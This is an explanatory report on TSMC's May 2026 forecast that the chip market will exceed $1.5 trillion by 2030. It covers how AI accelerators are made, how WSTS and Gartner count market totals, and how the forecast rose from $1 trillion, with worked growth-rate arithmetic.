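# TSMC's May 2026 forecast of a $1.5 trillion chip market by 2030

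## What TSMC announced, and the terms needed to read it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes chips that other companies design and sell. In spring 2026 it forecast that the semiconductor market, meaning the yearly value of all chips sold worldwide, would exceed $1.5 trillion in 2030. Its previous forecast was $1 trillion, Lee (2026) reported for Reuters in *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*. TSMC expected more than half of the 2030 market to come from artificial intelligence (AI) and high-performance computing (HPC). TSMC's HPC category includes PCs and network equipment as well as AI systems and other servers. The company showed customers the forecast alongside plans to build factories faster than before.

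The announcement is full of factory vocabulary. The easiest way into it is to follow one product from the designer's desk to the buyer.

### How an AI accelerator reaches a data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and several cloud companies design their own accelerators. Nvidia is called a "fabless" company because it owns no chip factory, or "fab". Its engineers decide where to place billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and how to wire them together, then hand over the finished design as a set of files.

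The files go to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Focus Taiwan's *AI to drive semiconductor growth to US$1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a May 2026 speech in which TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said that nearly all current AI accelerators are designed by one company and made by a foundry. He said this was because manufacturing has become steadily more complex and costly. A designer that leaves manufacturing to a foundry can put its money and people into the design.

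A foundry works on wafers, silicon discs that usually measure 300 mm (12 inches) across. TSMC's customers in the Asia-Pacific region used more than 2.1 million of them in 2025. A colleague of Zhang's told the same audience that, stacked, they would stand over 1,600 metres high, or about three-quarters of a millimetre per wafer. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, project part of the circuit onto it with light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this for each layer, which takes months. The finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, and a saw cuts them apart. The yield is the fraction of copies that work. A wafer has room for several hundred smartphone processors but only a few dozen of the largest AI chips.

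Each generation of this technology is a process node. TSMC's recent and coming nodes include N3, N2, A16, A14 and A13, where N stands for nanometre and A for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. N2, the "2-nanometre" node, went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). Node names once referred to a length on the chip, but they no longer do. For example, TSMC (2026) unveiled A13 in April for production in 2029 and said it would save 6% in area over A14. If the names were lengths, going from 14 to 13 would cut the area by about 14%.

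The TSMC chip described so far is a logic chip, meaning that it computes. To be useful, it also needs memory chips, which store data. The main types are DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Other companies make these, mainly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several DRAM chips stacked together and placed right beside the processor, so that data travels a very short distance over many connections. An accelerator with too little HBM is idle much of the time while it waits for data.

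Advanced packaging joins logic chips and HBM so closely that they work almost as one. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, which describes the order of assembly. The logic chips and HBM stacks first go side by side onto an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that TSMC produces in wafer form. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a sturdier base with connections coarse enough for an ordinary circuit board. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC's Lipen Yuan said at the Hsinchu symposium that the largest version in production in 2026 has room for 12 HBM stacks.

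An electronics manufacturer then mounts the packages on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling, and builds the boards into servers. Zhang named one such firm, Taiwan's Quanta Computer, as a TSMC partner. The servers go to a cloud company or an AI laboratory. A smartphone processor follows much the same route from designer to foundry to packaging, then goes to a phone assembler.

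### TSMC and its yearly symposium

TSMC was founded in 1987 and is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan. It describes itself as a "pure-play" foundry, meaning it sells no chips under its own name and so never competes with its customers. According to its annual report for 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. The factories it manages could process the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers a year. Three-quarters of its revenue came from companies headquartered in North America.

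With that many customers, TSMC sees a large part of the industry's plans before anyone else does, which is a fair reason to take its market forecasts seriously. But it also sells to the people it shows those forecasts to. Both its knowledge of the industry and its interest in selling are visible at its technology symposium, a series of meetings that starts in California each spring and then moves to Asia and Europe. In its press release, TSMC calls the symposiums its "largest annual customer events". In its 2026 invitation, it promised news of upcoming process nodes, packaging and plans to expand capacity.

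Customers need this early because chip design takes years. For example, carmakers' suppliers could start designing for an automotive version of the 3-nanometre node in 2023, but that version entered production only in 2026. A company choosing a node today wants to know when it will be ready and whether there will be enough factory capacity. A forecast of the whole market helps it judge how many other companies will want that capacity.

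The forecast had its own slot at the Santa Clara meeting. TSMC's highlights page lists Zhang as the speaker on "Market Outlook", ahead of colleagues on technology and manufacturing. Zhang is a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer whose responsibilities include business development and global sales. The $1.5 trillion figure is therefore the sales chief's view of the market, prepared for customers.

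### The headline figures

Zhang divided the 2030 market by what the chips will go into. The dollar amounts below simply apply each share to $1.5 trillion.

| Use | Share of the 2030 market | Value at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| AI and high-performance computing | 55% | $825 billion |
| Smartphones | 20% | $300 billion |
| Automotive | 10% | $150 billion |
| Internet of Things | 10% | $150 billion |
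| Everything else | 5% | $75 billion |

The Internet of Things means everyday objects with chips and a network connection, from smartwatches to factory sensors. The last row is what remains after subtracting the four named shares.

Zhang told the Hsinchu audience that smartphones and other mobile devices were the main source of growth over the past decade, and that AI will be the main source for the next decade "or far beyond". He also said the foundry business alone could reach $500 billion by 2030.

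Press accounts of the Hsinchu speech disagree on the largest share. Lee, working from TSMC's slides, gives 55%, as do Focus Taiwan and the Taipei Times. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese daily's news site, gives half in *台積張曉強：AI成未來十年半導體產業最重要驅動力 2030年達1.5兆美元*, which is probably rounding. 中評社's *台積電：AI助攻2030半導體產值1.5兆* (2026) gives about 40%, which looks like a mistake, since reports from TSMC's later symposiums still gave 55%. Unlike most of the others, that article also reports that Zhang credited memory prices, along with AI, for the size of the 2030 market.

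Reports also differ slightly on whether the market will reach or exceed $1.5 trillion. Lee's account of the slides uses the word "exceed", so it is safer to treat $1.5 trillion as a floor than as a point estimate.

### When and where TSMC presented it

Nenni (2026) published the $1.5 trillion forecast and all four shares in *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview* on 22 April 2026, although most coverage dates the forecast to 14 May. Nenni writes for SemiWiki, a website for the chip industry, and took the figures from a press briefing that Zhang gave before the Santa Clara symposium. The new number was easy to miss because it comes late in a paragraph whose heading is about the market reaching $1 trillion, and the article soon moves on to transistors. Nenni also noted that the forecast was TSMC's own perspective on the industry, although he thought the rest of the industry stood behind it.

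The figure was reported much more widely after the Hsinchu symposium on 14 May. Lee's Reuters report, published ahead of the meeting, gave the new forecast alongside the old one, showing the size of the revision. Other outlets reported it within hours, and TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* summarises Reuters and Taiwanese press coverage from the same day. A day later, Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) traced the revised outlook to Zhang's appearance at the North American event, which is consistent with Nenni's earlier date.

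TSMC then repeated the forecast at symposiums in Europe and China. It held the European symposium at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 28 May (the date is from SemiWiki's events listing), and Silicon Semiconductor's account of the meeting gives the same total and shares. The Shanghai symposium took place behind closed doors on 25 June. 陳 (2026), in *超預期！台積電2026中國技術論壇登場 估全球半導體今年破兆美元 N2與CoWoS產能狂飆*, relayed the figures from a Chinese newspaper, the *Shanghai Securities News*, and 信報's *AI丨台積電料全球半導體市場今年突破1萬億美元* (2026) also relied on mainland media.

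Zhang repeated the forecast in Yokohama on 3 July. TechNews' *台積電：2030 年半導體市場將突破 1.5 兆美元* (2026) took its account of the speech from the Japanese business daily *Nikkei*, and DIGITIMES's *台積電張曉強：2030年半導體市場突破1.5兆美元 AI與伺服器佔比過半* (2026) reported the same forecast. By then the number had begun to look low, because in June World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the chipmakers' statistics body, had forecast sales of about $1.5 trillion for 2026 itself (Huang, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*, 2026).

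TSMC's own pages support only part of this story. Its press release confirms the Santa Clara symposium of 22 April, its events calendar confirms the Yokohama event, and its highlights page confirms Zhang's title and subject. None of them contains the $1.5 trillion or the percentages. The press release is about new process nodes and packaging, and the highlights page offers its full recordings by invitation only. The forecast and its breakdown rest on journalists who saw the slides, heard the speeches or copied from those who did. The reports from Shanghai are second-hand. But Nenni attended a briefing, Lee had the presentation materials and the Taipei Times covered the Hsinchu meeting, and their figures match, so there is little reason to doubt that TSMC presented these numbers.

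### The expansion plans and compound growth

According to the same slides, TSMC planned to build nine phases of wafer fabs and packaging plants in 2026 and to expand capacity for 2-nanometre and A16 chips at a compound annual rate of 70% from 2026 to 2028. Lee also reported compound annual growth of more than 80% in CoWoS capacity from 2022 to 2027, an 11-fold rise in demand for AI accelerator wafers from 2022 to 2026, and progress at sites in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

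A compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly rate that would turn a starting figure into a final one:

CAGR = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

For example, TSMC's annual report puts the world chip market, excluding memory, at $611 billion in 2025 and projects growth of about 10% a year through 2030. Five years of 10% growth multiplies the starting figure by 1.10 five times, or by 1.61 in all, which gives about $984 billion. Dividing 984 by 611, taking the fifth root and subtracting 1 gives the annual growth rate again, 0.10 or 10%.

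Growth can vary widely from year to year without affecting the CAGR, because the formula uses only the first and last figures. A market could shrink for two years, grow sharply in the third and still have a CAGR of 10%. Because the $1.5 trillion figure includes memory and the $984 billion figure doesn't, the difference between them doesn't measure how much TSMC raised its forecast.

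## What the chip market total counts

The semiconductor market is the sum of what chip companies charge for the chips they sell to others. It includes the price of the chips in a phone or server, but not the price of the device itself. Because the total is in dollars, it grows when chips become more expensive, even if factories make no more of them.

Two totals for 2025 are in wide use. WSTS gives $795.6 billion, and Gartner, a research and advisory firm, gives $809 billion.

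### How WSTS and Gartner measure it

WSTS collects its numbers from chipmakers, 50 of which are members. According to *WSTS 2026年春季半導体市場予測について* (2026), a notice from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, "market" in WSTS statistics means chipmakers' sales to third parties, including device makers, contract manufacturers and distributors. Sales count regardless of the chipmaker's nationality or where its factory is. A sale to a distributor counts, but the distributor's resale doesn't, because the distributor isn't a chipmaker.

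According to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation* (2025), members submit revenue data on a fixed schedule and in return receive a consolidated report on the whole market, covering more than 150 products. WSTS adds estimates for companies that don't take part. For its forecasts, WSTS statistically combines members' expectations for the next four years, and the members then meet to adjust the result. As JEITA points out, competition law forbids them to discuss future prices or the balance of supply and demand at these meetings. This restriction is awkward when prices move as fast as they did in 2026.

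The market total covers a wider range of products than the word "chip" suggests. WSTS (2017) included LED lamps, solar cells and inkjet printer nozzles in its classification for 2018, though these are a small part of the total. Logic and memory made up two-thirds of the 2025 market, according to the product table in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

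Gartner publishes its total with a ranking of companies. In its preliminary ranking for 2025, Gartner (2026) put Nvidia first with $125.7 billion and Samsung second with $72.5 billion. TSMC's revenue of $122.4 billion would have placed it second, but it isn't on the list. Gartner lists Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD, whose sales already include the cost of the chips TSMC made for them.

Splitting each total into memory and everything else shows that the two sources differ by more than the totals suggest:

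| Sales in 2025, $ billion | WSTS | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230.0 | 220.1 |
| Everything else | 565.6 | 589.0 |
| Total | 795.6 | 809.0 |

Gartner counts about $10 billion less in memory sales than WSTS and $23 billion more in everything else. One likely reason for the second difference is Apple, which Gartner ranks ninth with $24.6 billion. Apple designs chips for its own devices and doesn't sell them separately, so under the third-party rule WSTS has no Apple sale to record. Apple's total is close to the $23 billion gap, but that may be a coincidence, because WSTS may count part of the same value when a foundry sells the chips to Apple, and both organisations have to estimate some companies' sales.

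Revisions account for much of the rest. Gartner's first total for 2025, published in January 2026, was $793.4 billion. Gartner raised it to $805.3 billion in April and to $809.0 billion in August. The second increase was entirely in memory. The first total based on WSTS data was $791.7 billion, published in *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* by SIA, the American chip industry's association. The two sources' first totals were therefore less than $2 billion apart. A gap of 1% or 2% between published totals for the same year means very little.

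### Why the $1.5 trillion must include memory

In its annual reports, TSMC uses a narrower definition of the market that excludes memory. It estimated that this market was worth $514 billion in 2024 and, in its next report, that it grew 19% to $611 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher than either figure for "everything else" in the table, so TSMC evidently uses another set of estimates.

TSMC has not published a definition of the market in its $1.5 trillion forecast, but the total almost certainly includes memory chips. At its 2025 symposium, where the forecast for 2030 was still $1 trillion, TSMC put the 2024 market at $656 billion, according to 3D InCites' *TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium*. That matches Gartner's (2025) final 2024 total of $655.9 billion, which includes memory. The WSTS total for that year was about $630 billion, so TSMC seems to have taken its 2024 figure from Gartner.

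That clue concerns the older forecast, but Zhang's speech in Hsinchu includes a clue about the new one. He said the market would pass $1 trillion in 2026, the Taipei Times reported. The market without memory would have to grow 64% in a single year to reach that figure, and at the growth rate in TSMC's annual report, it would reach only about $984 billion by 2030.

Growth from Gartner's $809 billion in 2025 to $1.5 trillion in 2030 would average about 13% a year. Starting instead from TSMC's $611 billion, which excludes memory, gives a misleading rate of 20%.

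### One accelerator in the accounts

Suppose a chip designer pays a foundry $4,000 to make, package and test the processor for one AI accelerator. The designer also pays a memory company $6,000 for the HBM, and sells the finished accelerator to a server maker for $30,000. These prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The three payments add up to $40,000, but the server maker has paid only $30,000 for everything in the package, because that price already covers the designer's payments to its suppliers. The market total doesn't count the foundry's $4,000 twice, since it includes the designer's sale and leaves out the foundry's.

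HBM is harder to count because the memory company is a chipmaker selling to a third party, so its $6,000 belongs in the total as memory. If the designer's full $30,000 is also included, the HBM is counted twice and the total is $36,000. McKinsey's *Hiding in plain sight*, an article on the industry's size, says analysts usually avoid this by crediting the HBM to the memory company and only the rest of the package to the designer. In the example, that makes $6,000 of memory and $24,000 of logic, or $30,000 in all. McKinsey itself credits the whole package to the designer, which gives the same total only if the memory company's $6,000 is subtracted.

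Under WSTS rules, the seller of a package that combines several kinds of chip should divide its billing among the product categories where possible, and otherwise report all of it under the most fitting one. This determines how much of the $30,000 counts as logic and how much as memory, but it doesn't by itself remove the memory company's earlier sale from the total. HBM sales passed $30 billion in 2025, according to Gartner, so counting all of them twice would inflate the world total by only about 4%.

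The same accelerator adds a different amount to each of the totals that TSMC uses:

| Measure | Example accelerator | World total in 2025 | TSMC's figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor market | $30,000 | $796–809 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Market excluding memory | $24,000 | $611 billion | about $984 billion |
| Foundry 2.0 | $4,000 | $305 billion | perhaps $500 billion |
| Revenue TSMC's customers earn from chips it makes | $24,000 or $30,000 | over $350 billion | over $1 trillion |

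The last two rows need more explanation.

### Foundry 2.0 and the $500 billion

A foundry's sales are what it charges for manufacturing, so they are much smaller than the value of the chips it makes. Traditionally, the foundry market included only companies that make chips for others. By that definition, it came to about $175 billion in 2025, calculated from Samsung's foundry sales of $12.63 billion and its 7.2% share, which Focus Taiwan reported from the research firm TrendForce.

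TSMC now prefers a wider definition, which it calls Foundry 2.0. It adds packaging, testing and the making of masks, the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern. It also adds integrated device manufacturers, companies such as Intel that design and make their own chips, but excludes memory makers. On an earnings call in January 2026, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei described Foundry 2.0 as logic wafer manufacturing, packaging, testing, mask making "and others", according to a transcript on SemiWiki. That suggests the definition counts the value of Intel's manufacturing, not the full price of its processors.

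TSMC estimated that the foundry market was close to $250 billion in 2023 by this definition, against $150 billion by the old one. It expected the wider market to grow about 6% in 2024, which would make it $265 billion, although the $250 billion figure is sometimes given for that year. In 2025 it reached $305 billion. TSMC's revenue was about 40% of the wider market and 70% of the traditional one, so the new definition makes TSMC look much less dominant.

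Zhang told the Hsinchu audience that the foundry sector could reach $500 billion by 2030. The growth this implies depends on which definition of foundry he used. TSMC says in its annual report that all its references to foundry will use the new definition from now on. Under that definition, the sector would grow about 10% a year from 2025, the same rate TSMC projects for the chip market excluding memory. Under the traditional definition, it would have to grow about 23% a year.

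Going by the annual report, the $500 billion seems to mean Foundry 2.0, but another of Zhang's figures suggests the traditional foundry market. He said TSMC had helped create more than $350 billion of revenue for chip companies in 2025, and that this would exceed $1 trillion in four years, the Taipei Times reported. If customers' revenue stayed the same multiple of what they pay TSMC, TSMC's own revenue would also nearly triple, to about $350 billion, or 70% of a $500 billion foundry market. TSMC already has 70% of the traditional foundry market, but only 40% of Foundry 2.0. Until TSMC says which definition it meant, any growth rate calculated from the $500 billion would be unreliable.

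### What TSMC's customers earn

The $350 billion figure is an attempt to measure TSMC's importance by the selling price of the chips it makes. IC Insights' *Using "Final Market Value", TSMC Became the Largest Semiconductor Supplier* (2013) used the same idea. It estimated that TSMC's customers had an average gross margin of 57%, so manufacturing and other direct costs were 43 cents of each dollar of sales. IC Insights treated all these costs as payments to TSMC, which gave a multiplier of 2.33 (1 divided by 0.43). On that measure, TSMC overtook Intel in the second quarter of 2013.

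The multiplier was higher in 2025. Customers' revenue of $350 billion was 2.86 times TSMC's $122.4 billion, which by the same method implies a gross margin of about 65%. Part of the increase may come from HBM, the memory inside customers' accelerators, which their revenue may include but TSMC's does not.

Whether the customer revenue figure includes HBM matters for the forecast. More than $1 trillion of customer revenue would exceed the $984 billion that TSMC's annual report implies for the whole 2030 market without memory, which also includes many chips TSMC doesn't make. So either the customer figure includes HBM and perhaps other parts of the finished product, or TSMC had come to expect market growth well above 10% a year by the time Zhang spoke, or both.

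3D InCites reported that at the 2025 symposium, TSMC said the chips it made for clients accounted for $250 billion of the $656 billion market in 2024 and would account for $500 billion of a $1 trillion market in 2030. The $250 billion and $500 billion figures measure the value of finished chips, but they are easy to confuse with foundry figures because they happen to match the size of Foundry 2.0 in 2023 and Zhang's later foundry forecast.

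### Chips that companies design for themselves

If a cloud company instead designs an equivalent accelerator for its own use and pays the same suppliers, the memory company's $6,000 of HBM sales still count toward the market total. But nobody sells the finished accelerator, so the designer's $24,000 is no longer counted. The total is 80% smaller, even though the cloud company has the same computing power.

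Two nearly identical accelerators can add very different amounts to the total, depending on who handles the sale under their owners' contracts. Many companies design a chip with help from a specialist such as Broadcom. If the specialist sells the finished chips to the cloud company, that is an ordinary sale to a third party. WSTS explicitly includes chips made to one customer's specification, and the manufacturer reports the shipments.

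According to McKinsey, analysts usually count the processors that a phone company designs for its own handsets only at cost, which is mainly what the company pays the foundry. This leaves out the profit that an outside supplier would have made on the same chip. McKinsey adds that profit and also includes cloud companies' own chips, valued at what those companies spend to design and make them. For 2024, it estimates $52 billion for device makers' in-house designs and $25 billion for chips that cloud companies and others design purely for their own use. With these additions and a fuller count of Chinese companies, its 2024 total is $775 billion, while most other estimates are between $630 billion and $680 billion. A forecast on McKinsey's definition therefore isn't directly comparable with TSMC's.

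Dataquest, a research firm that later became part of Gartner, had a rule for this problem decades ago. If a company sold chips to others, Dataquest also counted the chips the company used internally, at market price, but it excluded companies that made chips only for their own use. Under such a rule, a cloud company that began selling a few of its accelerators to outsiders would add all of them to the market total. Gartner's ranking includes Apple, so Gartner no longer excludes every company that makes chips only for its own use.

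### Complete server racks

A server rack contains accelerators and ordinary processors, along with circuit boards, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment. The semiconductor market total includes only the chips, at the price the chip companies charged. The chip revenue is easy to separate when a server maker buys the chips and builds the rack. In the example, the server maker might add about $6,000 to the price of the accelerator, and that amount is revenue for the server industry.

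Chip sales are harder to count when the chip company sells boards or whole systems itself, because the chip then has no separate price. The total already includes some parts that aren't chips, since WSTS has members report memory modules, which are small circuit boards carrying several memory chips, at the full price of the module. But chips make up nearly all of a module and a smaller share of an AI system, so analysts have to estimate how much of the system's price is for semiconductors. According to McKinsey, they usually also subtract something for the software that comes with a GPU.

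Estimates of Nvidia's sales have varied widely. Clarke (2024) noted in *Gartner differs from other analysts over Nvidia* that Gartner put the company's 2023 chip sales at $24 billion. Semiconductor Intelligence had forecast Nvidia's revenue for that year at $52.9 billion. Nvidia had reported sales of $18 billion for one quarter and forecast $20 billion for the next. Those two quarters total $38 billion, well above Gartner's figure for the whole year.

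Clarke (2025), in *Gartner upgrades Nvidia, drops Infineon*, reported that Gartner later raised its figure for 2023 to $34.8 billion. Gartner didn't explain in its statement why it had changed that figure. It also raised its 2024 figure from about $46 billion to $76.7 billion within two months. The 2024 increase alone equaled nearly 5% of that year's $656 billion world market, the total TSMC used as its starting point.

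## How the 2030 figure rose from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion

TSMC's 2025 forecast started from that $656 billion and ended at $1 trillion in 2030. TSMC had adopted the $1 trillion figure from others in 2022 and kept it for nearly four years, while chip sales slumped, recovered and then boomed. When TSMC raised the forecast to $1.5 trillion in April 2026, the market was already on course to pass $1 trillion that year.

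### Where the $1 trillion came from

TSMC at first credited the $1 trillion figure to the consultancy McKinsey, but it was in circulation at least a year before McKinsey's 2022 article. Applied Materials (2021), an American maker of chipmaking equipment, wrote on 15 January 2021 that "forecasters expect" the industry to reach $1 trillion by 2030, without naming the forecasters. It calculated that if equipment sales kept pace with chip sales, they would rise from nearly $60 billion in 2020 to more than $100 billion in 2030.

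That same month, Andrea Lati of the market research firm VLSI Research told an industry conference that chip sales would reach $1 trillion by "the early 2030s". Lammers (2021), who covered the conference for *Semiconductor Digest*, called the number startling. Another speaker put 2020 sales at $420 billion, so sales would have to grow 9% a year to reach $1 trillion in 2030.

A year later, a forecast of $1 trillion seemed almost cautious. Sales had risen 25% in 2021, to $583.5 billion by Gartner's count, according to Park's *$580 Billion Global Semiconductor Sales Expected to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2030*, an account of a *Wall Street Journal* report from January 2022. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* lists forecasts for 2030 that range from $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion. In December 2021, Singer, the editor of *Semiconductor Digest*, quoted Ajit Manocha, head of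 the equipment makers' association SEMI, who thought $1.2 trillion "very likely". Manocha expected the market to pass $1 trillion before 2030 if all the factories then planned opened by 2024 or 2025. He seems to have been right about the timing, but not because new factories greatly increased the supply of chips. Nenni attributes most of the growth in 2026 to higher chip prices.

McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade* set out assumptions for the $1 trillion figure. McKinsey started from sales of about $600 billion in 2021 and expected average growth of 6 to 8% a year, assuming that prices would rise about 2% a year and that supply and demand would return to balance. Nine years of growth at those rates gives sales of $1.01 trillion to $1.2 trillion in 2030, so the $1 trillion figure was the low end of McKinsey's range.

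McKinsey's forecast of which markets would drive growth has proved less accurate than its forecast of total sales. It expected cars to be the fastest-growing market, with demand tripling and their share of chip sales rising from 8% to 13–15%. It expected computing and data storage, the segment that includes AI servers, to grow 4–6% a year, more slowly than the industry as a whole.

Some people doubted the $1 trillion forecast at the time. In *Will the Semiconductor Industry Reach $1T by 2030?*, McLellan (2022) objected that McKinsey assumed steady growth and ignored the industry's cycles of boom and bust. He contrasted this with a talk by the analyst Michael Yang, who thought $1 trillion was within reach but expected a dip within one to three years. McLellan wrote that after such a dip, the market would probably not reach $1 trillion by 2030. The dip came in 2023. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor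 Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) gives 2024 sales of $630.5 billion, up 19.7% from the year before. That implies sales of about $527 billion in 2023, a tenth below Yang's figure for 2021. The recovery was much stronger than the doubters expected.

### How TSMC made the figure its own

In a *Fortune* article, *TSMC chairman Mark Liu describes how the world's largest chipmaker is reimagining the semiconductor industry*, Liu (2022) cited a McKinsey forecast of more than $1 trillion in chip sales by 2030. He wrote that high-performance computing (HPC) had overtaken the smartphone as a source of growth. To show how fast HPC was growing, he quoted a research firm's estimate that HPC chips would be a $13.7 billion market by 2027. The firm must have defined HPC very narrowly, because Nvidia's chip sales alone were nine times that amount in 2025.

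In early 2023 TSMC stopped attributing the $1 trillion figure to McKinsey. The abstract of a talk by TSMC's Dave Keller, published by SEMI, gives the figure without a source. By April TSMC was presenting a forecast with its own breakdown, with 40% from HPC, 30% from smartphones, 15% from automotive and 10% from the Internet of Things, as SemiWiki reported from that year's symposium. In May a TSMC senior vice president said "we estimate" in a video message recorded for an Applied Materials event (Lo 2023, *Video Message Transcript*).

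At the April symposium, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, joked that he would not forecast the current year, because he had predicted double-digit growth for 2023 and TSMC now expected a decline. SemiWiki pointed out that TSMC builds its forecast from its customers' forecasts, so the customers had been wrong too.

TSMC kept the same breakdown for well over a year. *Advanced CMOS drives sustainable semiconductor market growth* (de Bot, 2023), a set of TSMC slides from November 2023, labels it "TSMC Estimate" and adds the missing 5% for other uses. The slides list generative AI under HPC, alongside network switches, blockchain and mobile base stations. Taiwan News reported that Y.J. Mii, who leads TSMC's technology development, gave the same shares in Antwerp in May 2024. Another executive, Min Cao, still put HPC's share at 40% in September 2024, according to *TSMC VP Believes AI Can Push Semiconductor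 Revenue To $1 Trillion* (Zafar).

Zhang changed his forecast of each segment's share of the 2030 market before he changed the total. In spring 2025, he raised AI and HPC to 45% and cut smartphones to 25%, but left automotive at 15%, the Internet of Things at 10% and the total at $1 trillion. Taiwan News (2025) reported that he expected the market to grow about 10% that year. In 2026, he raised the total to $1.5 trillion and the AI and HPC share to 55%, cut smartphones to 20% and automotive to 10%, and kept the Internet of Things at 10%. Capacity describes the increase in the total as taking roughly two years, but Zhang repeated the $1 trillion figure in Hsinchu in May 2025, so the public forecast changed in less than a year.

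Although TSMC knows a lot about its customers' plans, it raised its 2030 forecast to $1.5 trillion only after other industry forecasts had risen. In December 2025, WSTS forecast chip sales of $975 billion for 2026. The following month, TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026) said the market would pass $1 trillion in 2026, about four years earlier than most forecasts, which had assumed ordinary cycles and steady growth.

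### The revision in dollars

The table applies each version's shares to its total.

| Use | 2023–24 version | 2025 version | 2026 version | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | $400 billion (40%) | $450 billion (45%) | $825 billion (55%) | +$375 billion |
| Smartphones | $300 billion (30%) | $250 billion (25%) | $300 billion (20%) | +$50 billion |
| Automotive | $150 billion (15%) | $150 billion (15%) | $150 billion (10%) | none |
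| Internet of Things | $100 billion (10%) | $100 billion (10%) | $150 billion (10%) | +$50 billion |
| Everything else | $50 billion (5%) | $50 billion (5%) | $75 billion (5%) | +$25 billion |
| Total | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | +$500 billion |

AI and HPC account for $375 billion of the $500 billion increase, or three-quarters. TSMC had only moved $50 billion from smartphones to AI and HPC in the 2025 version, and it did not lower its forecast for any other use in the 2026 version.

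The forecast for smartphone chips rose by $50 billion, returning to its 2023 level, even though their share of the total fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that increase may come from higher memory prices, since the total almost certainly includes the memory chips in phones.

The shares are too coarse to show that TSMC's automotive forecast is unchanged, even though the table gives the same dollar amount for both forecasts. All the shares are multiples of five, and if TSMC rounded to the nearest five points, a 10% share of $1.5 trillion could be anything from about $113 billion to $188 billion. The safer conclusion is that cars contributed little to the revision. The increase for AI and HPC is more certain, because $375 billion is much larger than any rounding error.

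### The growth each version implies

A forecast of $1 trillion by 2030 was more ambitious in some years than in others. The table shows the constant annual growth needed to get from sales in various years to the forecast for 2030.

| Starting year | Sales that year | Forecast for 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $420 billion | $1 trillion | 9.1% |
| 2021 | $600 billion | $1 trillion | 5.8% |
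| 2023 | $527 billion | $1 trillion | 9.6% |
| 2024 | $656 billion | $1 trillion | 7.3% |
| 2025 | $807 billion | $1.5 trillion | 13.2% |
| 2026 | $1,170 billion | $1.5 trillion | 6.4% |

The sales figures come from sources that count slightly differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But the required growth ranged from below 6% to above 9% while the forecast stayed at $1 trillion. People seem to have kept that figure because it was round and familiar.

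The last two rows are based on figures that Zhang showed journalists in April 2026. According to Nenni, the market grew 23% in 2025, rather than the 10% TSMC had expected, and TSMC projected growth of about 45% for 2026. Growth of 23% from $656 billion in 2024 gives $807 billion for 2025. A further 45% gives $1.17 trillion for 2026, which fits Zhang's statement that the market would pass $1 trillion that year. Starting from WSTS's slightly lower total for 2025, the market would have to grow 13.5% a year to reach $1.5 trillion by 2030.

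Nearly all of the extra growth in the new forecast falls in 2026. The forecast implies average growth of 13% a year, nearly twice the average in the 2025 forecast, but after 2026 the market needs only 6 to 7% a year to reach $1.5 trillion. The 2025 forecast required a similar rate after its first year. With growth of 10% in 2025, sales would have been $722 billion, and reaching $1 trillion from there would have taken 6.7% a year.

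TSMC therefore raised the level of the market and left the growth rate after 2026 almost unchanged. The old forecast implied 2026 sales of about $770 billion. The new 2026 figure is $1.17 trillion, which is 52% higher, and the new 2030 figure is 50% higher. Growing $1.17 trillion at the old rate of 6.7% a year for four years gives $1.52 trillion. TSMC hasn't explained its method and may well have built the forecast up from each end use, but updating the starting point alone would have produced about the same total.

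ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, also started too low, as TSMC did. In November 2024 it forecast that chip sales would exceed $1 trillion by 2030, growing about 9% a year from 2025 (ASML, 2024). That implies 2025 sales of about $650 billion, but actual sales were about $150 billion higher.

### Why Zhang said the forecast had changed

Zhang mainly attributed the increase to AI advancing far faster than expected, Focus Taiwan reported. He said AI could be "the most important and influential technology in human history".

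A more specific argument concerned inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Symposium*, reports that the shift from training models to running them would be the bigger source of growth. Silicon Semiconductor gives the reasoning in its account of the European symposium. Inference happens in many more places than training, including data centres, phones and other devices. Models produce their output in tokens, which are small units of text, images or other data. Each token takes computing power, so using AI more requires more chips. If AI makes people more productive, they have a reason to spend more on it.

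Demand for inference is a reasonable case for growth up to 2030, but it fits this forecast less well because most of the forecast growth comes in the first year. Sales rise by about $363 billion between 2025 and 2026, then by about $330 billion over the next four years combined. If inference drives demand for the rest of the decade, it is odd that annual growth should drop from 45% to 6 or 7% just as inference becomes the main source of demand.

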